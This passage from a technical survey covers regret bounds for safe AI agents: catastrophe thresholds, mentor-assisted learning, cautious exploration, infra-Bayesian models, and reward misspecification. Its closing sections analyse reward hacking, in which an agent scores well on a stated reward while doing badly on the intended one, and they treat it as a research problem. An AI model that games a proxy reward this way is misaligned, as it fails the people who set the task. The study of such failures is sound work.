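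The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the states of the world come from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of the designer's reward function, where the simplest distribution is the one that the shortest computer program can describe. In Minecraft, a game where players build with blocks, such a distribution might fill the world with random blocks or only air, and any city that people had built would be gone. A malicious agent could do worse by building a city that the designer detests.

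An agent's expected performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥).

In one example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic, because it has lost half of the difference between the two values. A robot that knocks over a vase would normally score only slightly below the baseline.

The same regret can be harmless or catastrophic. Suppose the best possible value, V⁺, is 100 and an agent achieves 60, so its regret is 40. If V₀ is 50, deploying the agent was a good idea. If V₀ is 90 and V⊥ is 40, the agent is 0.6-catastrophic. A regret bound R rules out η-catastrophic performance if

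R < (V⁺ − V₀) + η(V₀ − V⊥).

In the second case, regret below 10 guarantees that the agent is better than no agent, and regret below 35 rules out 0.5-catastrophic performance. To use a regret bound this way, a designer has to estimate all three reference values, and the bound must use the intended reward.

Estimating V⊥ may be difficult. Which distribution is simplest depends on the programming language, and Marklund and colleagues give only an informal argument that simple distributions are bad for people in complex environments.

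The definition also applies to average performance. With the same reference values as in the second case, suppose an agent achieves 100 in 99 percent of runs and 40 in the rest. Its average is 99.4, well above the baseline, so its performance isn't catastrophic for any η. Yet the outcome of one run in a hundred is no better than a world unrelated to what people want. Limiting that risk requires a bound on the probability of catastrophe, which some theorems about agents that ask for help provide.

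## Limiting the chance of catastrophe by asking for help

To limit the probability of catastrophe directly, theorists can change what regret measures. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, from a fatal medical error to a bioterrorist attack. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run. Regret over T rounds is then

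m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T − a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T,

where aₜ is the chance that the agent's action in round t avoids catastrophe, and mₜ is the same chance for the action a mentor would have taken.

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent adds a 0.001 risk of catastrophe per round. An average loss of 0.001 would be excellent for the headline site, but here the agent's chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. Sublinear regret doesn't solve this. If the risks over T rounds add up to √T, the average risk per round goes to zero as T grows, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−√T), which also goes to zero.

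To keep the total risk at 1 percent, the agent can take a risk of about one in a million per round over 10,000 rounds, but only about one in 100 million per round over a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero as the horizon grows. Risk still accumulates within each run, so the designer has to choose a more cautious agent for a longer horizon, as in Kosoy's theorems.

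The agent never observes its payoffs, just as someone who gets home safely after a risky drive doesn't learn how likely a crash was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what they would do.

### An agent that must keep asking

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, while the mentor never does.

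In this construction, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 in each round and picks one of two actions. An adversary has divided this range into equal sections and tossed a coin for each section to choose its safe action. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section, and its risk rises steadily toward the middle. The agent learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answer in another.

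Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the agent has to guess there and picks the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. If the risk rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong action in a section this narrow has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The risks add up to about 11, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

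Using more sections would leave more of them without a question, but would also make each mistake less risky. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong in every round would have at least a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The adversary therefore needs many more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than rounds. If questions become rare enough as the horizon grows, such a number of sections exists for any long enough run.

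### When occasional questions are enough

The adversary wins because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern. The positive theorem assumes that this policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, a doctor might operate whenever a measurement exceeds some threshold. The class of all such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes her operate at the lower of two measurements but not at the higher. In the adversary's construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.

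A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are somewhat random, so that no small group of them comes up much more often than its share. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This number is infinite for thresholds, because the adversary can always pick a measurement between the highest one the learner knows is too low and the lowest one it knows is high enough.

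The theorem also assumes local generalization, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The added risk must be at most L times the distance between the situations, for some fixed L. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L is 0.01 per millimeter, applying the mentor's decision about one spot to the other adds at most 0.001 to the risk. Without this assumption, a single wrong action could be fatal, and no agent could avoid catastrophe even when the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are somewhat random.

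The 2024 algorithm combines a standard learning method, called Hedge, with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random, favoring those with higher weights.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it saw the mentor take the action it now plans to take. If even that situation is too different, it asks.
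4. Otherwise, it takes the planned action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits the risk from each one. The mentor must have taken the same action in the earlier situation, since otherwise local generalization provides no assurance about that action.

If n numbers describe each situation, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/(2n+1)), while the risk from each mistake shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+1)). Total regret therefore shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is sublinear. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

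| Numbers per situation | Rounds | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 3 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 61% |

When ten numbers describe each situation, reducing the total added risk to 0.01 takes 10⁴² rounds. The computation is also impractical. If the VC dimension is 10 and one number describes each situation, the agent may need weights for about 10⁵⁶ policies in a run of a million rounds.

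### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor in the situations the agent encounters, so, like regret calculated episode by episode without resets, it does not count the harm of getting into a bad situation. It also covers only safety, while people usually want an agent to achieve something too.

Plaut and colleagues address both problems in the 2025 paper. They start the mentor and the agent in the same state and compare the total rewards of the two runs. The environment may contain traps and infinitely many states, and it never resets. If the mentor presses the button that leads to heaven and the agent presses the one that leads to hell, regret is T − 1 over T rounds. The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

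The first begins with a learner that sees the correct action after every round. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class with a Littlestone dimension of 5, a suitable learner makes at most five mistakes. If it instead sees the mentor's action only in a random 1 percent of rounds and learns only from those, it still makes at most five mistakes in these rounds. Since they are a random sample, it makes at most 500 mistakes overall on average.

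The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar situations. If the check limits the added risk of each mistake to 0.00001, 500 mistakes add a total risk of at most 500 × 0.00001 = 0.005.

The third reduction derives a reward guarantee from the safety guarantee without changing the algorithm. Safety alone isn't enough, since a surgical robot that never moves may harm nobody but be useless. The agent never observes its payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The safety bound therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that describe how likely the agent is to reach particular states.

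They then split the regret into two parts by asking what reward the mentor would get in each state the agent reaches:

regret = (mentor's reward in its own states − mentor's reward in the agent's states) + (mentor's reward in the agent's states − agent's reward in those states).

Suppose the run lasts 100,000 rounds, with a reward between 0 and 1 in each. If each of the 500 mistakes changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.00001, the agent's chance of being in any group of states never differs from the mentor's by more than 0.005. The agent therefore loses at most 0.005 × 100,000 = 500 in reward from being in worse states. It also loses at most 1 from each wrong action, or another 500. Total regret is at most 1,000, or 1 percent of the maximum reward.

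In the final theorem, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe each state, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With one number per state, regret and the number of questions are each about 32,000 over a million rounds, or 3 percent. With ten numbers per state, reaching 3 percent takes about 10³³ rounds. An earlier bound for environments with infinitely many states has the same exponent, but it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake.

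The agent doesn't see rewards either, so this bound holds for every reward function that depends on the state and action and stays between 0 and 1. If the designer's intended objective has this form, the agent does almost as well as the mentor by that objective, even if nobody has written it down. Kosoy's 2018 proposal called for this kind of result, but the benchmark here is the mentor instead of the best possible policy.

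### What the mentor has to provide

If the mentor earns 60 percent of the best possible reward, the theorem guarantees the agent only about 60 percent. Kosoy's 2019 agent could become much better than its mentor, but it needed a finite list of hypotheses and a reward signal.

The mentor also has to be very safe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and an agent with a small regret bound can do about as badly. In a long enough run, such a mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, so an agent that causes one has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

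The theorems assume that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act, and that the mentor's action depends only on the current state, which the agent can fully observe. Taylor's example of a mentor who takes over a half-built nuclear reactor is a problem for the second assumption. The 2025 theorem helps somewhat, because an agent that closely follows the mentor's policy rarely reaches states that the mentor wouldn't have reached. But if the mentor's next step depends on reasoning that nobody recorded, the state is incomplete and the theorem doesn't apply.

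### Noticing that something has changed

The agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are. Experiments with the video game CoinRun suggest that this is difficult. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent often jumped over it and kept running to the right-hand wall, because the training levels never showed whether the goal was the coin or the wall. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, served as the mentor.

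Asking for help improved the agent's score, but the agent asked at the wrong times. When it asked because it was unsure which action to take, it usually asked at the wall, after passing the coin. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, a program that looks for observations unlike those in training. None of their methods did better than asking at random moments.

To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, which a designer usually couldn't do. One was given the screen and asked for help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other was given only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It asked more often when the coin was absent, and mostly near ledges, where the mentor could help the agent land in a good place. The researchers concluded that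 the agent's internal representation probably didn't include the coin. An agent that used this representation to measure similarity would treat a level with a moved coin as familiar, and so wouldn't ask for help.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up in which the mentor finishes the level once the agent asks for help. Sophisticated detectors again did no better than asking at random. The best method gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to get help on levels that took a long time. This works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, but help would often come too late if the wall killed the agent.

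### Acting safely without a mentor

If no mentor is available, an agent may still have a safe default, such as doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow a policy it learned in training or abstain for a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit to how negative the reward can be. The policy works in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less similar to that one.

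Their agent always abstains in situations beyond a distance of ln T from the familiar one. Within that distance, it divides situations into small groups and follows its policy in each group until evidence shows that the policy does harm there. Regret is sublinear if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But the allowed distance grows with the number of rounds, from about 9 for 10,000 to 14 for a million, so the agent accepts larger single losses in longer runs. The theorem limits average loss but doesn't make the total chance of catastrophe vanish. Liaw and Plaut also prove that sublinear regret is impossible if every situation is at a distance of T, because the agent can't explore safely.

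Plaut also reports a test of abstaining in which 12 language models worked as agents on 144 simulated tasks. A prompt told them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On scales from 0 to 3, their average safety score rose by 0.40 and their helpfulness score fell by 0.03. The test had no comparison prompt that only asked the models to be careful, so the improvement may not come from the option to quit.

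*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a more capable default. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that developers have trained in a simulator or on past data. SOOPER scores harm separately from reward and must keep the expected harm in each episode within a limit. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the limit, the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 25 and harm so far of 10, SOOPER takes an action with an estimate of 12 but not one with an estimate of 16, ignoring discounting.

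SOOPER improves its main policy in a learned simulation. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the main policy then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn. The main policy therefore learns to avoid needing the cautious one whenever it can safely earn more. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode and has sublinear regret compared with the best policy that meets the budget. It can therefore do much better than its starting policy, while the agents that learn from a mentor have no such guarantee. On a real remote-controlled race car driving around three tires, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout training.

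The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's error estimates are reliable and that the environment resets after each episode. The budget applies to each episode separately. If a crash counts as 1 against a budget of 0.01, SOOPER is allowed a 1 percent chance of crashing in every episode, again ignoring discounting. The chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a crash could be as low as 0.00004. This may be acceptable for a model car that someone can repair. If a crash would end all later episodes, the designer would need a budget that shrinks as the number of planned episodes grows, and a cautious policy that already meets it.

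## When the true environment fits none of the agent's models

Kosoy's delegating agents are guaranteed to learn only if their hypotheses include the true environment. An agent in the physical world can almost never meet this condition. It has to compute what each hypothesis predicts and which actions would be best if that hypothesis were true, so its hypotheses must be far simpler than the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* points out that an exact description of the real world would need an astronomically large number of states.

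The world also contains the agent and others like it. If Alice tries to simulate Bob while Bob simulates Alice, she never finishes. Kosoy and Pathak describe the same difficulty in terms of regret. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy with low regret against every strategy in the class may lie outside the class. If Alice's low-regret strategy is outside it, Bob's assumption about her is false and his regret bound no longer applies. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

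Even AIXI's hypotheses leave out any world that contains a second AIXI, because the hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not. One partial solution gives every agent access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what such agents will do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that all the agents have to use the same oracle, as if someone had designed them together. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds agents that modify themselves as another difficult case.

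### A penalty for the distance from the truth

A designer could keep the simple models and accept a loss that depends on how wrong they are. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests looking for bounds of the form

regret ≤ sublinear term + c·d·T,

where d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest model and c is a constant. Suppose the sublinear term is √T, c is 1 and d is 0.02. After 2,500 rounds, both terms are 50. After a million rounds, the sublinear term is 1,000 and the other is 20,000. However long the agent learns, the bound allows it to lose 0.02 per round.

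Such bounds are rare in reinforcement learning. They typically require a model to be close to the truth in every state, but realistic approximations tend to be inaccurate in some states. If a traffic model is accurate except on days with a football match, those days determine d. Another approach lets the environment change adversarially and measures regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight. For some problems with changing states, however, this regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

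### Models that leave something open

Kosoy's remedy, infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alexander Appel, lets a model describe only part of the environment. A model is then a set of environments with no probabilities assigned to them. It is true if the real environment belongs to the set, so several models can be true at once. A household robot's model could use ordinary probabilities for how a cup falls and a wide set of possibilities for what people do. Within the limits of the model, people may behave differently every day and react to what the robot did before.

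The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected value in the set. For a model M, infra-Bayesian regret is

Reg(π, M) = max min V(π′, μ) − min V(π, μ),

where both minimums run over the environments μ in M, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. The first term is the most that someone who knew M, but not the actual environment, could guarantee. If regret is at most R, the agent earns at least this amount minus R in every environment in M. When M contains only one environment, the formula gives ordinary regret.

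### Two levers

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two levers. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 gives the same reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round. Lever 2 guarantees an average reward of 0.4 per round and lever 1 guarantees only 0.3, so an agent that always chooses lever 2 has no infra-Bayesian regret.

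Suppose the probabilities are always 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent earns about 4,000 from lever 2, when it could have earned about 7,000 from lever 1. Its ordinary regret is about 3,000, but its infra-Bayesian regret is zero. Always choosing lever 1 would be riskier, since the ordinary regret would be about 5,000 if the probabilities were 0.3 for lever 1 and 0.8 for lever 2.

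Aryal and colleagues' agent sticks to lever 2 even if lever 1 repeatedly gives more reward. They defend this because someone could be making lever 1 look attractive in order to lower its reward later. But an agent could also keep regret low by trying lever 1 and going back to lever 2 as soon as the agent's reward fell too far behind 0.4 per round.

The same idea lets an agent learn when it has several models. Call the model above A, and add a model B in which lever 1 pays with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and lever 2 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Under B, the agent can guarantee 0.5 per round by pulling lever 1. The agent starts with lever 1 and switches permanently to lever 2 if its total earnings fall more than 200 below what 0.5 per round would have earned.

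If B is true, the chance of a switch within 10,000 rounds is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 percent, so the possibility of switching adds about 1 to expected regret. If only A is true, lever 1 may pay as little as 0.3. The agent then falls behind B's guarantee by about 0.2 per round and switches after about 1,000 rounds, having earned 100 less than A guarantees. If lever 1 pays a little more, the agent switches later but loses less in total. Regret is therefore at most about 100 under either model, or 0.01 per round. The agent may never learn which model is true, but it doesn't need to as long as it earns what the more generous one guarantees.

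### Graded models

A set either includes an environment or leaves it out. A graded model also gives each environment μ an offset b(μ), and the agent judges a policy by the lowest value of

V(π, μ) + b(μ).

An environment with a large offset is less likely to determine the minimum, so it has less influence on the agent's choice. (The full theory can also multiply V by a scale factor.)

Offsets can express guarantees that plain sets can't. Suppose a designer wants an agent to do at least as well as some policy π₀ in any environment whatsoever. A plain set of all environments is useless for this, because one of them never gives any reward and so every policy has a worst case of 0. Now let V be the average reward per round, between 0 and 1, and set

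b(μ) = 1 − V(π₀, μ).

The policy π₀ then scores exactly 1 in every environment. A policy with regret of at most ε must score at least 1 − ε everywhere, which means that V(π, μ) ≥ V(π₀, μ) − ε for every μ. If π₀ is "always choose lever 2", two of the environments look like this:

| Probabilities for levers 1 and 2 | Offset | Score of always choosing lever 1 | Score of always choosing lever 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
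| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Always choosing lever 1 has a worst score of 0.5, so it violates the guarantee even though it does better in one environment.

An agent can meet this guarantee by copying π₀. It's harder to match whichever of several policies turns out to be best, and traps can make it impossible, as in Kosoy's two-button example.

Graded models can also express agnostic guarantees. Start with an ordinary hypothesis ν, and let each environment's offset be its total variation distance from ν, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. A policy's average reward can't differ between two environments by more than this distance. Its lowest score is therefore V(π, ν), and a policy within ε of the best for ν earns at least

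best value for ν − distance from ν to μ − ε

in the true environment μ. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sees an advantage in this translation. An agent that does best on average over ordinary hypotheses doesn't seem to get an agnostic bound automatically, while infra-Bayesian theory has a corresponding kind of average that does imply regret bounds. The choice of distance matters, though. Over 100,000 flips, coins with a 50 and a 51 percent chance of heads are almost perfectly distinguishable, so their total variation distance is close to 1 and the guarantee is nearly empty.

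Offsets also appear when an agent updates a plain set of environments. After an observation, the infra-Bayesian update increases each environment's offset by the value the agent would have expected in that environment if it had observed something else. Without this increase, an agent might choose the plan with the best worst case and then abandon it halfway through because a different environment had become the worst one.

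### How fast such agents can learn

Sets add little when there are finitely many levers. Kosoy and Pathak note that standard algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve regret of about √T in that case. Sets become useful when there are too many actions to try separately, or when actions change the state of the environment.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies the case with infinitely many actions. In one example, an algorithm sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed but unknown average number of leisure trips, and how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Each model specifies the average number of trips and leaves the division open. As in the example with two levers, the algorithm follows the most generous model it hasn't yet ruled out. Its regret is measured against what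 the best fixed timing would achieve under the worst division of trips, and over N days it grows roughly as √N.

The theorem assumes that each model consists of linear equations about average outcomes and that a limited number of parameters describes all the models. Regret grows only as the logarithm of N if every misleading model differs from the true one by some minimum amount. A misleading model is one that guarantees at least as much reward as the true model but whose best action is inferior. The difference is measured between the average outcomes that the two models allow for that action.

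The restriction to equations matters because models made of inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy proved that regret in D dimensions grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)) for one family of problems that approaches such models. With D = 21, this is N^0.9. Ignoring constants, that is about 250,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √N. The intervals for the two levers are also inequalities, but they don't cause this difficulty with so few actions.

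*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* reduces the regret bound's dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear and extends the theory to episodes with changing states. Its algorithm estimates the environment with an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's predictions contradict it. Another bettor, the pessimist, bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can win forever, and the predictions must eventually stop contradicting the true model or overestimating rewards. The pessimist is necessary because a model allows a set of possibilities, so a prediction can overestimate rewards without contradicting the model. For example, if a lever gives a reward of at least 0.7 under a model, and the actual reward is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 never contradicts the model.

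For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 400,000 episodes. If both bounds use the same reward scale, the new one becomes better than the earlier one only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million in this example. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical.

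Kosoy and Pathak's fast algorithm from 2026 covers only bandits, and it requires the possible outcomes to form a ball. If the outcomes are probabilities over a finite list, such as which symptoms a patient has, even finding the best action for a known model is NP-hard in general. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction with hypotheses that can each allow several answers. The learner may also give several answers at once, and it makes a mistake if none is correct or if the true hypothesis rules any of them out. Depending on the hypothesis class, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors.

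### A lower benchmark

Sublinear ordinary regret is impossible in the two-button example. Infra-Bayesian regret avoids this result by lowering the benchmark from T to T/2. If a single model leaves open which button leads to heaven, the highest expected reward an agent can guarantee is T/2. An agent that tosses a coin achieves this, so its infra-Bayesian regret is zero, although it still goes to hell half the time.

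A lower benchmark can still be useful. In the bed net example, we can include the worlds with susceptible and resistant mosquitoes in one model and count protected households directly. Giving everyone the standard net then guarantees 600 protected households in either world, even though the system never learns who falls ill. If the mosquitoes are susceptible, however, this protects 200 fewer households than would have been possible.

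Sets also incur the linear loss found in agnostic bounds, but it appears in the benchmark instead of the regret bound. If a model includes everything within 0.02 of a simple hypothesis, its guaranteed reward may be 0.02 lower per round, or 20,000 lower over a million rounds. The advantage of sets is that they can be narrow where the designer's knowledge is good and wide elsewhere. For example, a traffic model can be precise about ordinary days and vague about days with football matches.

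A designer can also include narrow models alongside wide ones. An agent with low regret for all its models earns, on average, about as much as the highest reward that any true model guarantees. Suppose the agent with two levers also had a model in which lever 1 pays with probability at least 0.65. If that model were true, low regret would require the agent to earn about 0.65 per round. But every added model gives the agent more to learn, which can make the regret bound larger.

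Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. In their experiment, one lever gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In risky worlds, the 70 percent lever also had a small chance of giving a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put safe and risky worlds into one set, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky.

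| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better in risky worlds only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better lever and lost about 0.4 per round. As with Kosoy's "Bayesian paranoia", this loss doesn't shrink with experience.

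## When the stated reward differs from the intended one

The infra-Bayesian bounds protect an agent against wrong beliefs about its environment, but they still measure regret with a reward function that somebody has to supply. If that function isn't what the designer wants, a better model of the environment doesn't help. The designer can only limit the loss by limiting the difference between the stated reward and the intended one.

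### The basic inequality

Let S(π) be the stated value of a policy π and I(π) its intended value, and suppose the two differ by at most e for every policy. Let π* be the best policy by intended value, and let the agent's policy π have a stated regret of at most r. Then I(π*) is at most S(π*) + e, and I(π) is at least S(π) − e, so

I(π*) − I(π) ≤ S(π*) − S(π) + 2e ≤ r + 2e.

Intended regret is therefore at most stated regret plus 2e, because the stated reward may undervalue the best policy by up to e and overvalue the agent's policy by up to e. Both can happen at once. If two options each have a stated value of 0.5 but intended values of 0.5 + e and 0.5 − e, an agent with no stated regret may choose the worse one and lose 2e.

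On the news site with two headlines, clicks understate the value of the plain headline by 0.2 and overstate the value of the teaser by 0.3, so e is the larger error, 0.3. The program's stated regret is 0.01 per visitor, so its intended regret is at most 0.61. The actual intended regret is 0.36. The bound is correct but useless, because even a program that always shows the teaser loses only 0.4. If e were 0.02, the same stated regret would limit the intended regret to 0.05 per visitor.

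Learning reduces r but not e, so the 2e term acts like the linear term in the agnostic bounds, except that it comes from an error in the reward rather than in the model. The inequality also requires the bound e to hold for every policy, including those nobody has tried.

### One large overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a sharper bound that treats overestimates and underestimates separately. Let x* be the best option by intended value and x̂ the best by stated value. For any option x,

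I(x*) − I(x̂) ≤ [I(x*) − I(x)] + [I(x) − S(x)] + M,

where M is the largest amount by which the stated value exceeds the intended value of any option. The two brackets add up to I(x*) − S(x). Since x̂ has the highest stated value, S(x̂) is at least S(x), so I(x*) − S(x̂) is no larger than that sum. Replacing S(x̂) with I(x̂) then adds at most M.

The inequality holds for every x, so we can use whichever x gives the lowest bound. In the headline example, that x is the teaser, and the bound is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.4. A program that always shows the teaser loses exactly this amount.

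Underestimates matter only for the chosen x, while M depends on every option. Suppose an editor has 1,000 headlines. The best has an intended value of 0.7 and a stated value of 0.68. If the stated reward overestimates none of the others, the loss is at most 0.02, however badly it underestimates them. But if one headline with an intended value of 0.1 has a stated value of 0.9, the program picks it, and the loss is 0.6.

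Buckman and colleagues study agents that learn from a fixed set of past records, where the stated value of a policy is an estimate. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate has a good guarantee only if the records are informative about every policy. They argue that real tasks rarely meet this condition, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the records cover most policies poorly. Some bad policy will probably have a high estimate by luck.

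To fix this, they subtract a margin of error from each estimate. If the margins are valid, no policy's adjusted score is too high, so M is at most zero. Regret is then at most twice the margin for one good policy, plus however much worse that policy is than the best one. If the best headline has a margin of 0.02, regret is at most 0.04, even if the site has no data on the other 999 headlines.

These margins cover errors from having too little data. Counting a million more clicks would shrink the margin for clicks almost to zero, but clicks would still overstate how well the teaser informs people. To protect the editors, the margin would also have to cover the difference between clicks and informed readers. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which is pessimistic about anything new, doesn't need a separate margin for each action.

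### Proxies that can never be hacked

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly on the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If they are unhackable, raising the stated value can never lower the intended value, so a designer might hope for a simplified reward that is incomplete but harmless in this sense.

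Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A stated reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random. A robot that cleans more of those two rooms gives up at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner.

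The robot can also safely ignore some differences in value, but not all. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it can treat them as equal, because any two rooms are worth more than the third. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot can't treat them as equal, because the kitchen is worth more than the attic and the bedroom together.

Even the safe examples fail once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4. Under the reward that ignores the kitchen, the first policy scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner prefers the second by 1.4 to 0.5.

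Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable across all policies, either they rank every policy in the same order or at least one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

The proof is short if the agent can choose at random between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one. In a non-trivial unhackable pair, some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both. A mixture of these two follows the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. For example, another policy might tie with the mixture at p = 0.6 by the stated reward and at p = 0.4 by the intended reward. The mixture at p = 0.5 would then be worse than this policy by the stated reward but better by the intended one, so the pair would be hackable. In an unhackable pair, every policy must therefore tie at the same p by both rewards, which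 means that both rank policies identically.

A longer proof covers policies that choose at random separately in each state. The result also holds if we consider only policies whose stated value is within some fixed distance of the best, so a designer can't escape it by pointing out that the agent has low stated regret. But if the set of policies is finite, like the deterministic policies in a finite environment, there are always non-trivial unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the intended reward.

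The definition is strict because it ignores the size of a reversal. A proxy counts as hackable even if it could make the owner's room only a millionth less clean. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, although a policy with a low stated value and a high intended value is usually harmless. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. To find out how much harm a proxy could cause, we need a measure of how much two rewards disagree.

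### Changes that leave the ranking intact

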